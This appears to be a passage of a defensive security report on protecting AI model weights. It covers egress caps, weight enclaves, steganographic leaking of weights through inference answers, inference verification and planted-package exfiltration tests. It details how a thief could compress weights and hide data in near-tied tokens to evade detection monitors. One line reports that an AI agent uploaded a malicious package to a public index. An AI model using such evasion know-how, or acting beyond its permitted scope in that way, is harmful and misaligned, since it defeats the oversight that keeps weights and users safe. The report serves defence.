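Supercomputer centres have dealt with this conflict longer than AI companies have. Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones: computing, data storage, user access and management. They strongly recommend separate physical networks, including one for management and another for high-speed traffic. Only the access zone connects to the outside world. Even there, machines that transfer large amounts of data often aren't behind a conventional firewall, because it would slow them down.

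The guide is much less specific about protecting traffic within the computing zone. It says the speed, novelty and complexity of the hardware can make suspicious activity hard to detect, and that users may accept security measures only if they don't noticeably slow the system.

In May 2026, NIST followed the guide with more detailed requirements (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which adapt 60 of its general security controls to supercomputers and name protecting AI models as one of their purposes. These requirements start from NIST's moderate baseline, while the SL5 draft starts from stricter government requirements, so an AI company should probably treat the NIST document as a minimum.

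Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs, is one of the closest examples of zero trust in a large AI cluster. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Researchers log in through their universities, receive short-lived certificates and connect through locked-down, dedicated gateway machines. Administrators use separate accounts, hardware security keys and an isolated management network, and no account has full rights over every service. An outside team can cut off one user or shut down a whole gateway without waiting for Isambard's own staff.

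Like Hugging Face, Isambard-AI uses Tailscale for part of its internal network. But administrators need a fresh token to join, so an intruder couldn't enrol machines with a reusable key as the agents did at Hugging Face.

These checks cover the routes into the machine. Alam and colleagues write that supercomputers normally rely on a trusted internal network for the best performance, and that encryption is not yet as widely used in high-speed networks and parallel file systems. They were still working on encryption and on separating users within the computing system. They also found the zones could confuse people and would be harder to manage as the service grew.

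Isambard-AI serves many research groups, so much of its security work is keeping users apart. A company's main training run may be the only job on the fabric. This makes separation simpler, but theft of the weights would do more damage, and a malicious library in the training image would be on every host from the start.

### Weight enclaves and training at several sites

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues places weight enclaves inside a larger internal network with no internet connection. An enclave's boundary lets in approved code and prompts from other systems, while a hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to make stealing the weights impractically slow.

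Under the draft, the fabric isn't automatically trusted, even inside the enclave. GPUs and other accelerators must prove their identities to one another before exchanging data, without relying on the hosts, and must encrypt everything they send between chips. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The 2,000 hosts in the example run would need at least a very large room.

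Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a transfer exceeds the outgoing limit, someone has to carry the data on encrypted physical media. These rules are a serious problem for companies that want to train one model at several sites. *ScaleAcross* describes a network design for such training and notes that the main GPU fabrics are built mainly for a single data centre.

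Suppose the example run used two sites, each with a full copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, each site would have to send the other 2 TB of gradients at every step. With 20-second steps, this would require 800 Gbit/s in each direction. No limit on outgoing traffic could allow this and also prevent theft of the weights, because the gradients are as large as the weights.

Less frequent exchanges reduce the average bandwidth but don't remove the conflict. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of machines can train on its own for about 500 steps before sharing its changes. In the example, the two sites would exchange data every 2.8 hours and need only about 1.6 Gbit/s. Malicious code could still use that connection to send a full copy of the weights in 2.8 hours.

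Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange gradients once a day on physical media. The 2 TB would fit on a single portable drive. But the sites would train separately for 4,320 steps between exchanges, and the two copies of the model might diverge too much. Reinforcement learning may suit this arrangement better than ordinary training because much of the work is generating answers, which each site can do alone.

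The alternative is an encrypted link between the enclaves. The draft already allows such links between other parts of the internal network, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether even this arrangement could keep out the most capable states.

The ban on direct links seems stricter than necessary if a malicious library is the only threat. If the link connects only two equally well-protected enclaves, a library that sends weights across it doesn't get them to the attacker. But an attacker might also break the encryption devices or compromise whichever site proves weaker. A company defending against criminals could reasonably accept that risk, while one that expects a determined state attack would have more reason to keep each training run at one site.

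### Does an enclave abandon zero trust?

An enclave looks a lot like the perimeter that zero trust was supposed to replace. It has a strong boundary, and inside it thousands of machines exchange data without a decision point checking each request. A malicious library that gets in can exploit this much as an intruder could in the corporate networks Kindervag described, with their weakly protected interiors.

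However, NIST's version of zero trust allows small perimeters, including a single gateway around a group of resources. Rose and colleagues also call the seven tenets an ideal that an organisation may not be able to implement fully. But they tell organisations to authenticate every connection and encrypt all traffic on their own networks. An enclave with an open, unencrypted fabric would not meet these two requirements, while the SL5 draft's enclave comes much closer to meeting them.

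More identity checks inside the enclave would do little to stop a malicious library that already has the job's identity. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents on supercomputers. An attacker's instructions can hijack an agent that has logged in correctly, so verifying the agent's identity doesn't show whether a request is part of its task.

The number of machines in an enclave matters less than how much their permissions differ. If all 2,000 hosts run the same image and train the same model, malicious code that spreads from one host to another gives the attacker only the parts of the model missing from the first host. If the enclave also contains a different model, or an inference server that accepts outside prompts, the attacker gains a second target or a possible way out. A company with several sensitive models should therefore give each one its own enclave,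 or at least put each job in a separate partition with its own encryption key.

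## Limiting what can leave the cluster

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out of the cluster. Egress controls restrict outgoing traffic without having to distinguish malicious code from the approved job. A gateway at the edge of the cluster can block or slow a connection regardless of what opened it, so it works even against a malicious library that has the training job's full access to the model.

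The gateway can restrict where traffic goes and how much of it leaves. For a training job, restricting destinations provides most of the protection. Inference servers have to send data to unknown outside users continually, so the company has to limit how much they send.

### Destinations, proxies and name lookups

Default deny applies to traffic leaving the cluster as well as traffic inside it. The company lists the outside destinations each job needs, and the gateway blocks everything else. For the example training run, the list can be empty because the packages are already in the image and the training data is in internal storage.

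A job that needs an outside service should reach it through a proxy, a server that opens the connection for the job. The hosts then need no route to the internet. The proxy can check which job is making the request and record how many bytes that job sends. *SNAS* (2026) describes egress controls for sandboxed programs at the data company Snowflake. These controls also restrict which ports the proxy will use and how many connections each sandbox may open.

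Name lookups need their own rule because they can carry stolen data out of the cluster even if the firewall blocks every connection. Before a program connects to a named server, it asks a name server for the address. If the cluster's name server doesn't know the name, it normally passes the question on, and it eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner. The name itself can contain stolen data, which that server then receives. The cluster's name server should therefore answer only for names on the approved list, and the firewall should block access to any other name server.

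An attacker can still send data out of the cluster through an approved service. Cloud storage providers often serve all their customers from the same addresses, so a rule that lets a job upload to the company's account may also let malicious code upload to the attacker's account. The proxy can't distinguish the two uploads if the traffic is encrypted. The company can ask the provider to accept uploads from its network only into its own accounts, or it can have the proxy decrypt and inspect each request. Decryption makes the proxy a valuable target, because it then handles everything the jobs send. Removing the outside service is usually safer. The redesigned training job does this by sending its metrics to an internal host in fixed-size records.

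### What blocking outbound connections would have done to SolarWinds

The best-known supply-chain attack shows how much a simple rule limiting outbound destinations can achieve. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had put a backdoor into updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network-management software. The backdoor lay dormant for a while and then contacted an outside server for instructions. Nearly 18,000 organisations were potentially exposed, but the attackers went further at only a small fraction of them, which CyberScoop puts at at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

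US Senator Ron Wyden asked the cybersecurity agency CISA whether firewalls could have neutralised the malware by blocking outgoing connections from the servers that ran Orion. CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall set to refuse every outbound internet connection "would have neutralized the malware". It had also seen some victims whose firewalls did this, which blocked the backdoor's attempts to connect and stopped the attackers from getting any further.

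Monitoring did much worse than the firewall rule, which worked without anyone recognising the malware. CISA's own intrusion-detection system missed the attack because nobody yet knew what to look for, and CISA knew of no government agency or company whose tools for spotting unusual network behaviour would have caught it.

CISA added that blocking outgoing connections doesn't stop every type of intrusion and may not be feasible for some agencies. Orion was well suited to this blocking. According to Wyden's letter, SolarWinds' chief executive had said that Orion servers didn't need to contact unknown servers on the internet.

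A training job is like Orion in this respect, but an inference server has to answer anyone with an account, including an attacker who opens one. A list of approved destinations can't exclude that attacker, so the company has to limit how much data leaves.

### How long it takes to send 2 TB

The example model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them takes 40 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s and 44 hours at 100 Mbit/s. To make the theft last a year, the company would have to limit total outgoing traffic to about 0.5 Mbit/s, or 5.4 GB a day.

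*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) traces the idea of limiting uploads as a defense against weight theft to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt. The defense relies on the weights being far larger than the text a model normally produces, so under such a limit a thief would need a long time to send them out.

The right cap depends on how quickly the company would notice a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts that take months or years. In the last group, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. The two and a half days that Hugging Face needed in July would have been too long under a cap of 100 Mbit/s.

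The cap has to apply to the cluster's total traffic. *SNAS* limits bandwidth per compute node, which suits its purpose of protecting shared infrastructure. But if each of the example's 2,000 hosts could send 1 Mbit/s, together they could send 2 Gbit/s, enough to copy out the weights in 2.2 hours. A company that keeps the same model at several sites also has to add up the sites' caps, because a thief could take a different part of the weights from each.

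Training can work under a very low cap. The redesigned job's metrics need only 1.6 kbit/s. A cap of 32 kbit/s would be 20 times that, and sending 2 TB through it would take about 16 years. The weight store has to be inside the same boundary, since a single checkpoint is 12 TB. The finished model also has to reach the inference servers, so the company would either put those servers inside the boundary or carry the weights to them on an encrypted drive.

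### Why inference is harder

Suppose the inference servers produce a million tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes of text per token. That is 32 Mbit/s, enough to send out 2 TB in 5.8 days. The company can't set the cap on outbound traffic below that rate without delaying answers, unless it makes the answers smaller.

A thief probably couldn't use all of this traffic. Ordinary customers would complain if they received scrambled weights, so the malicious code would have to send the data to accounts that the attacker controls, hidden in plausible answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long this would take with a simple formula:

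*T = Mc / (ENs)*

Here *T* is the time in days, *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 attacker accounts out of 100 million daily users, and an *s* of 10%. The table applies the formula to their four types of service.

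| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than compression. A service that sends video needs so much bandwidth that a cap gives almost no protection. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images, speech and video, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need only enough bandwidth for text. The image and video models still need their own protection, but a thief couldn't use their bandwidth to steal the language model.

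Longer thefts also give defenders more chances to detect them. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, a thief stealing from the text-only service would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing with uncompressed weights and an 83% chance with compressed ones. The 0.1% is a guess, and the calculation ignores the possibility that sending data faster might make detection more likely.

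### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, so that they run faster. A thief can compress a model further because the stolen copy doesn't have to run immediately. After the theft, the thief can repair the damage from compression with extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, though 1.15 bits is closer to 14-fold for a model stored at 16 bits per parameter. At 0.58 bits, the score fell to 48.4%.

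The results were less impressive for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so more training might have recovered more of the loss.

They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might still work after 160-fold compression, but this is much less certain because they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not run full tests of the resulting model. Nobody outside the leading companies can easily check how well their largest models compress. A cautious defender should probably assume at least 16-fold compression, which would shrink the example's 2 TB to 125 GB.

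Making a model harder to compress doesn't seem to help much. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression and raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%.

### Compressing the answers

The company can also compress each answer on the servers inside the boundary and restore it on a machine outside, which gives customers the same service through a much smaller connection.

Standard compression software reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts which words are likely, and a compressor can encode likely words in fewer bits. Earlier researchers had compressed Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size this way. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, roughly doubled the compression of chatbot answers by adapting the predicting model to different subjects. The method is lossless, but it requires running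 a small language model on each side of the boundary.

Asking the model for a shorter version of its answer, then compressing that version, brought the figure down to about 3%. The shorter answers did as well as the originals on a coding test and a mathematics test. But customers might miss the fuller explanations, and a company could hardly shorten a long program or legal document this way.

The most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the boundary writes an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a large model inside answers them. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. However, much of the improvement came from letting the small model reason for longer. On grade-school mathematics problems that only the stronger models had solved, the small model corrected 23% of its wrong answers with the large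 model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for the large model's answer on most tasks.

The next table compares the effects of compressing the answers and compressing the weights in the example. The figures are for the worst case, in which the thief can use the entire cap.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
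| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 32 Mbit/s: a million tokens a second as plain text | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours |
| 3.2 Mbit/s: the same text compressed to 10% | 58 days | 3.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s: shortened and compressed to about 3% | 185 days | 12 days |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | About a year | 23 days |
| 32 kbit/s: a cap for the training run | 16 years | About a year |

Compressing the answers roughly cancels out the thief's compression of the weights. Even with both, a thief could take the inference server's copy of the weights in 12 days. A good security team would have time to notice the theft, but the cap shouldn't be the only defense.

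### Checking answers by running them again

The company can also reduce how much data a thief can hide in the model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose inference verification, which checks that an answer came from the approved model running normally.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers from a generator that starts from a known value, called the seed. If the company runs the same model again with the same prompt and seed, it should get almost exactly the same answer. Malicious code that changes tokens to carry hidden data will produce an answer that doesn't match.

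In the proposed design, the inference servers, which handle customers' requests, log every prompt, answer and seed. A verification server isolated from them reruns a random sample with trusted code and a trusted copy of the model. The security team investigates large differences between the logged answers and the rerun. Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the model can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time.

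The two runs don't match perfectly even when nothing is wrong. GPUs may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way. To avoid detection, a thief would have to hide data within those differences, and Rinberg and colleagues proved limits on how much would fit.

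The paper reports tests on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. This increased the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to over 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions, a large difference for a company that handles millions of answers a day.

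In the example, 0.5% of 32 Mbit/s is 0.16 Mbit/s. The full 2 TB would take more than three years at that rate, and a copy compressed 16 times would take 72 days.

This protection depends on the verification server not being compromised. Rinberg and colleagues assume that it isn't, and that nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers will be checked. If the company builds both servers from the same container image, a malicious library could end up on both, altering answers on the inference server and approving them on the verification server. The verification server needs different software, with as few outside packages as possible. It also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs the same protection as the inference servers.

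Verification covers only the content of the answers, so the design depends on the malicious code having no other channel, such as a second network connection or the timing of its replies. The destination rules are still needed to block other connections, and a gateway could send answers at regular intervals to make their timing less useful for leaking data.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief might change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. If the security team set a more sensitive alarm, enough traffic would eventually trigger it by chance.

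*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that accumulates evidence over many answers. The test starts with a score of one. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above one if the mismatches look worse than usual, or slightly below one if they don't. Harmless traffic tends to keep the score low. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200.

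Between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch, so the test also considers how close the choice between the two leading tokens was. Rounding errors can easily change a near tie but rarely change a choice that wasn't close.

The researchers used 250 harmless answers from each model to set the test's thresholds and learn its normal mismatch rates. With these settings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. This guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the traffic used for setup. A software update or a change in what customers ask could require repeating the setup.

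When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test caught the attack in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The researchers compared it with a version of the 2025 method that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That version missed the same attack completely and raised false alarms on every harmless stream. The 2025 paper didn't specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, so another version might do better.

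An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because the malicious code can limit its changes to tokens that were nearly tied. For the model Qwen3-32B, the test caught every stream that carried 0.026 hidden bits per token, typically after 85 answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. That model's harmless answers contained more mismatches, which made the altered tokens harder to distinguish.

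At a million tokens a second, 0.030 bits per token is about 30 kbit/s. Stealing the example model at that rate would take nearly 17 years, or about a year if the thief compressed it 16-fold. So the attacks the test missed were slow, at least for a model this large. The company should still keep the seeds away from the inference software where it can, although that software normally needs random numbers to choose tokens.

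### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic described most of its other new security measures as established good practice but called these controls more experimental.

To limit outbound data, Anthropic's staff first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which also helped them detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. It hasn't published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

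Anthropic has also started building inference verification. One of its employees, Keri Warr, is an author of both verification papers and the paper on compressing answers. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that ran on production inference and checked that outputs came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes to answers in transit through its systems. Signing had revealed one rare, harmless error. The check against the weights matters because signing alone wouldn't expose a malicious library that altered an answer before the server signed it.

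The draft SL5 standard requires a hardware-enforced cap at the boundary of each weight enclave. A software limit can fail if an attacker takes control of the machine that applies it. In *SNAS*, for example, a program in the operating system's kernel calculates when each packet may leave. That is enough for ordinary sandboxed code, but code that took over the kernel could remove the limit. A physically slow connection doesn't have this weakness. A serial link limited to 115,200 bits a second would take 4.4 years to send the example's 2 TB, whatever software ran at either end.

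Thiergart and colleagues' main assumption is that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. The training run in the example easily meets this condition. The inference servers produce text equal in size to the full weights every 5.8 days, so they meet it only if the company compresses the answers, verifies them or serves fewer customers from each enclave.

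To reduce the output, the draft suggests that a company move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or summarise results before sending them out. The company can also remove a model's "thinking" text, the intermediate reasoning that often makes up much of what it generates, and send only the final answer. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly considering a company that uses its best models for its own research. Such a company could accept a much tighter cap than one with millions of customers.

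The proposal doesn't set specific limits because they depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. It also recommends that companies monitor traffic for hidden data and unusual patterns, and the NIST control it builds on calls for regular exfiltration tests. The hardware cap is there in case the monitoring fails.

### What a bandwidth cap misses

A cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A thief who already has an encrypted checkpoint needs only its 32-byte key, which takes about half a millisecond to send at 0.5 Mbit/s. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't protect small secrets either. In the slowest case they report for an attacker without the seed, the alarm typically went off after 14 answers, which could have carried roughly 470 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit key. The company therefore has to keep checkpoint keys off the inference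 servers as far as possible.

Small models are also easier to steal. A model with 10 billion parameters occupies 20 GB at two bytes each, which would take less than four days to send at 0.5 Mbit/s, or under six hours after 16-fold compression. If a company keeps its best model in the same enclave as a small model trained to imitate it, it should base the cap on outbound data on the small model's size.

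Algorithms are smaller still. Ten megabytes of source code, enough for a large training system, would take under three minutes to copy out at the same rate. Much of the code is also on researchers' laptops, where a cap on data leaving the weight enclave doesn't apply. A competitor who obtained the code would still have to pay for the training, but might save years of research.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The weights in the example fit on a portable drive, and under the SL5 draft, large transfers travel on encrypted physical media, so some drives are authorized to leave. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the decryption key at the destination and having two people accompany each drive. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both leave physical theft out of their estimates.

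If a copy of the weights gets out, a watermark might show where it came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label, which can record the data centre and the time, in one layer of a small model by slightly changing some of the weights. Adding it took a tenth of a second. They could still read the label after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

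## Testing whether a planted package can get weights out

The limits on outgoing data, the small training core and the policy on checkpoint keys all depend on how the company has configured its cluster. A forgotten proxy or a token with too many permissions could defeat them without anyone noticing. The most direct test is for the company to plant a harmless package in its own systems, have it act like a compromised dependency, and see how much of a fake model it can get out.

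### The package and the dummy weights

The package follows a fixed list of steps. It records the time, the host and the identity it runs under. It then looks for credentials and notes where each one is and what it permits, without copying any. Next, it requests a dummy checkpoint, tries to contact a test server in each network zone, and sends data to a collector that the company runs outside its network. Everything it sends carries a marker so that investigators can distinguish the test from a real attack.

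If the weight store refuses the package's request for the dummy checkpoint, the package should try to send random filler data to the internet instead. Otherwise, the test could miss an open route out.

The dummy checkpoint contains random numbers, in the same format and under the same access policy as a real one. The training-job test uses a separate small job that loads this checkpoint as its model. The job should use the same container image and network rules as the main run. It needs 16 hosts to show whether copies of the package can combine their parts of the model over the GPU fabric. Running it for 14 days takes about 43,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the example run.

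The planted package must stay inside the company. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public Python index. If an AI agent runs the test, it should not have permission to publish anything outside the company. The package should also run only on listed hosts and stop working after a set date.

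A senior manager authorises the test in writing, and one member of the security team has the power to stop it. The other responders shouldn't know about it, or the time they take to detect it won't reliably show how quickly they would detect a real attack. A lab that rents its GPUs also has to check the provider's rules on security testing.

The package first goes through normal screening, to see whether anyone catches it. Whatever the result, the company then approves it and tests it on a laptop, in the build system, in a data-processing worker and in the training job, because each gives it different access.

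### What to record

For each test, the company counts the requests the package made, the requests enforcement points refused, the working credentials it could reach, and the zones where it contacted a test server. The company measures outgoing data at the collector because the cluster's own logs may miss a route nobody knew about.

Time to detection runs from the package's first action until a person starts investigating, so an unread alert doesn't count as detection. Time to revocation runs from the start of that investigation until the package's last successful request, because a credential can keep working after an administrator thinks it has been revoked.

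This table gives invented results for one company.

| | Laptop | Build system | Data-processing worker | Training job, first attempt | Training job, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the test ended | Access revoked | Ran for 14 days | Access revoked | Stopped after 2 hours | Access revoked |
| Requests refused | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 0 | 11 of 20 |
| Working credentials within reach | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
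| Other zones reached, out of 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dummy weights received outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **197 GB** |
| Filler received outside | 30 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not sent |
| Time to detection | 3 hours | More than 14 days | 12 minutes | More than 2 hours | 9 days |
| Time to revocation | 40 minutes | Not measured | 25 minutes | Not measured | 5 hours |

### How to read the results

The first attempt in the training job didn't test any of the defences. The package was waiting for the job to save its first checkpoint, which it would have done 2 hours and 13 minutes into the run, but a researcher reclaimed the GPUs after two hours. No data left the cluster, but the result is "0 of 0" because the package hadn't requested anything.

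In the repeated test, the package sent the dummy weights through an outside service that records training metrics, at 2 Mbit/s. A copy of the example model compressed 16-fold would take up 125 GB, so the company should treat the loss of 197 GB as a complete theft, even though it is only a tenth of the model's full 2 TB. Faster detection would have helped far more than faster revocation. If the security team had noticed after one day instead of nine, the package would have sent only about 24 GB.

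The build system's result is also bad, even though it has the highest share of refused requests. The one credential the package could reach allowed it to upload container images, and nobody noticed for two weeks. An attacker could have used that credential to put code into the training job. The laptop's six credentials need the same scrutiny, especially if one can submit jobs. The data-processing worker did well because its refused request for a checkpoint raised an alert that someone read.

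Even a series of good results is fairly weak evidence that the defences work. If ten different test packages each had a 26% chance of getting weights out, all ten would still fail about one time in 20. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the people who wrote the test. A package that does get weights out is much more informative, because it shows a route that the company can close.

Tests also need enough time. According to AFCEA, a US association for military communications, the Pentagon's zero-trust chief, Randy Resnick, criticised single red-team attacks (simulated attacks by hired or in-house hackers) and wanted the attackers to stay for three weeks or a month. After a surprise test, it makes sense for attackers and defenders to work together. The US Sixteenth Air Force describes assessments in which the two groups fix a problem and immediately rerun the test.

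### What NIST requires

NIST already has a control for this kind of testing, SC-7(10). As Thiergart and colleagues reproduce it, the control requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to "conduct exfiltration tests" at a frequency they choose. In the accompanying discussion, NIST suggests penetration tests, checks for hidden data, and comparisons of traffic with its expected volume and type.

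The control doesn't specify where a test should start, so a company could try to send a file from an ordinary laptop, record that the firewall blocked it, and never test code inside a training job. Thiergart and colleagues include the control in their draft SL5 standard but don't say how often to test. Testing every three months, and after any major change to the training image or network, seems a reasonable minimum.

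### Why a maturity score isn't enough

RAND uses CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) in its first four security levels. The model covers five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. For each area, it describes what an organisation would have in place at each of four stages. At the highest stage, for example, an organisation routinely tests its deployed applications with automated tools and blocks suspected exfiltration.

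These are sensible goals, but the model doesn't include a test of whether malicious code inside an authorised program can get data out, so a company could honestly rate itself at the highest stage and still lose 197 GB in the planted-package test. The model also leaves out incident response and the details of monitoring and alerting, so it gives little guidance on how quickly a company should detect or stop a theft. CISA describes it as a general guide and not "a strict set of requirements".

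NIST's demonstrations come closer to a real test. For their 19 example systems, Borchert and colleagues set up virtual machines in every part of the laboratory's networks and ran software on them that imitates attackers. They controlled the simulated attacks over a separate management network, so they didn't have to open extra routes through the firewalls they were testing. They also had an isolated environment where they could infect a copy of a system and study the damage.

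The scenarios include stolen credentials, users who try to open something they shouldn't, and calls between services. The first three systems left out stolen credentials and service calls, but all the scenarios were in scope for the last 13. In the service scenarios, both programs have valid identities and comply with policy, and the test is whether policy allows the call. A malicious library in the training job would pass this test, because policy allows that job to read checkpoints.

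None of the listed scenarios involves malicious code inside an authorised workload. In the most relevant one, a user loses access to the public internet during a session with highly sensitive data. A similar rule for training jobs would have blocked the outside metrics service in the invented results.

Borchert and colleagues also found that when a system has several decision points, they usually don't share information. One might have a record that a host failed a security check while another still treats the host as trusted. A planted package could expose this, since some of its credentials would keep working after others had stopped.

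Meeting a checklist of security requirements is more convincing when the assessment includes simulated attacks. PEO Digital, the US Navy's digital services office, reports that the Navy's Flank Speed cloud service met all 91 of the Pentagon's target-level requirements and 60 of 61 advanced ones. The assessment in spring 2024 took two months to prepare and a month to run, and included penetration testing. But Flank Speed is an office system with more than 560,000 users, and the published results don't include how much data the testers got out or how quickly anyone noticed.

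Such assessments are hard to carry out on a large scale. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon expects to run short of capacity for them and has asked vendors how AI could help. An AI company has an easier task because it needs to run the planted-package test in only a few kinds of place.

### Where a small lab should start

Borchert and colleagues recommend first listing everything that needs protection, then writing access policies and gradually adding controls, with monitoring already in place. They suggest basing the policies partly on observed traffic to avoid blocking legitimate work. But that traffic may already include a malicious library's connections, so the company should allow an outside destination only if someone can explain it.

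The next table gives a possible order for a lab with 20 researchers and 64 rented GPUs. The costs are rough estimates.

| Step | Researchers' time | Cluster throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete stray copies of the weights and give jobs that read weights their own cloud account | 2 weeks | None |
| 2. Block outgoing traffic from GPU hosts except to listed destinations, and record its volume | 2 weeks | None |
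| 3. Lock package versions and wait three days before updating | 1 week, then an hour a month per researcher | None |
| 4. Run the planted-package test on one eight-GPU host for two weeks every quarter | 1 week per quarter | About 2% |
| 5. Run the data loader as a separate program without GPU access | 3 weeks | Probably under 1% |

This comes to about 18 weeks of one person's time in the first year, or roughly 2% of the researchers' total. The lab shouldn't wait until it can afford a complete system to take the first steps. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found in 2022 that even partial zero trust could help if well-trained defenders supported it. A small lab probably has nobody watching alerts at night, so its gateway should block unknown destinations automatically.

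### Where a frontier developer should start

A frontier developer has more to protect and can change its own buildings, networks and chips. The estimates here are for the example run and 100 researchers who currently work with raw weights.

| Step | Cost to researchers | Cluster throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the weight enclaves and negotiate with chip makers | Little at first | None yet |
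| 2. Find every copy, encrypt checkpoints and restrict the keys | Little, mostly work for security engineers | Up to 0.6%, from decrypting at restarts |
| 3. Close the training run's outgoing routes and cap the inference servers' traffic | Some tools need internal replacements | None for training |
| 4. Run the planted-package test | Little | 0.2% of the example run per test |
| 5. Reduce the training job to a small, reviewed core | Delays whenever someone changes the core | Very little for text data |
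| 6. Replace notebooks that read weights with reviewed jobs | At 2 hours a week each, equal to five full-time researchers | None |
| 7. Move all work on weights into enclaves with isolated accelerators | Potentially large | Unknown; current confidential computing slowed single-host training by 11–27% |

Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't influence a chip's design retroactively, so planning starts with the enclaves even though they are finished last. The group wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The last step could also prevent a company from training one model at several sites.

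### Whether strict controls slow research too much

If strict controls slowed research by 10%, a year's work would take almost six weeks longer. Anthropic recently accepted a delay of about that length, postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

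Strict controls can also slow safety research. A ban on notebooks, for example, would probably hurt interpretability researchers the most. If strict controls cause a careful company to fall behind, a less careful one may take the lead.

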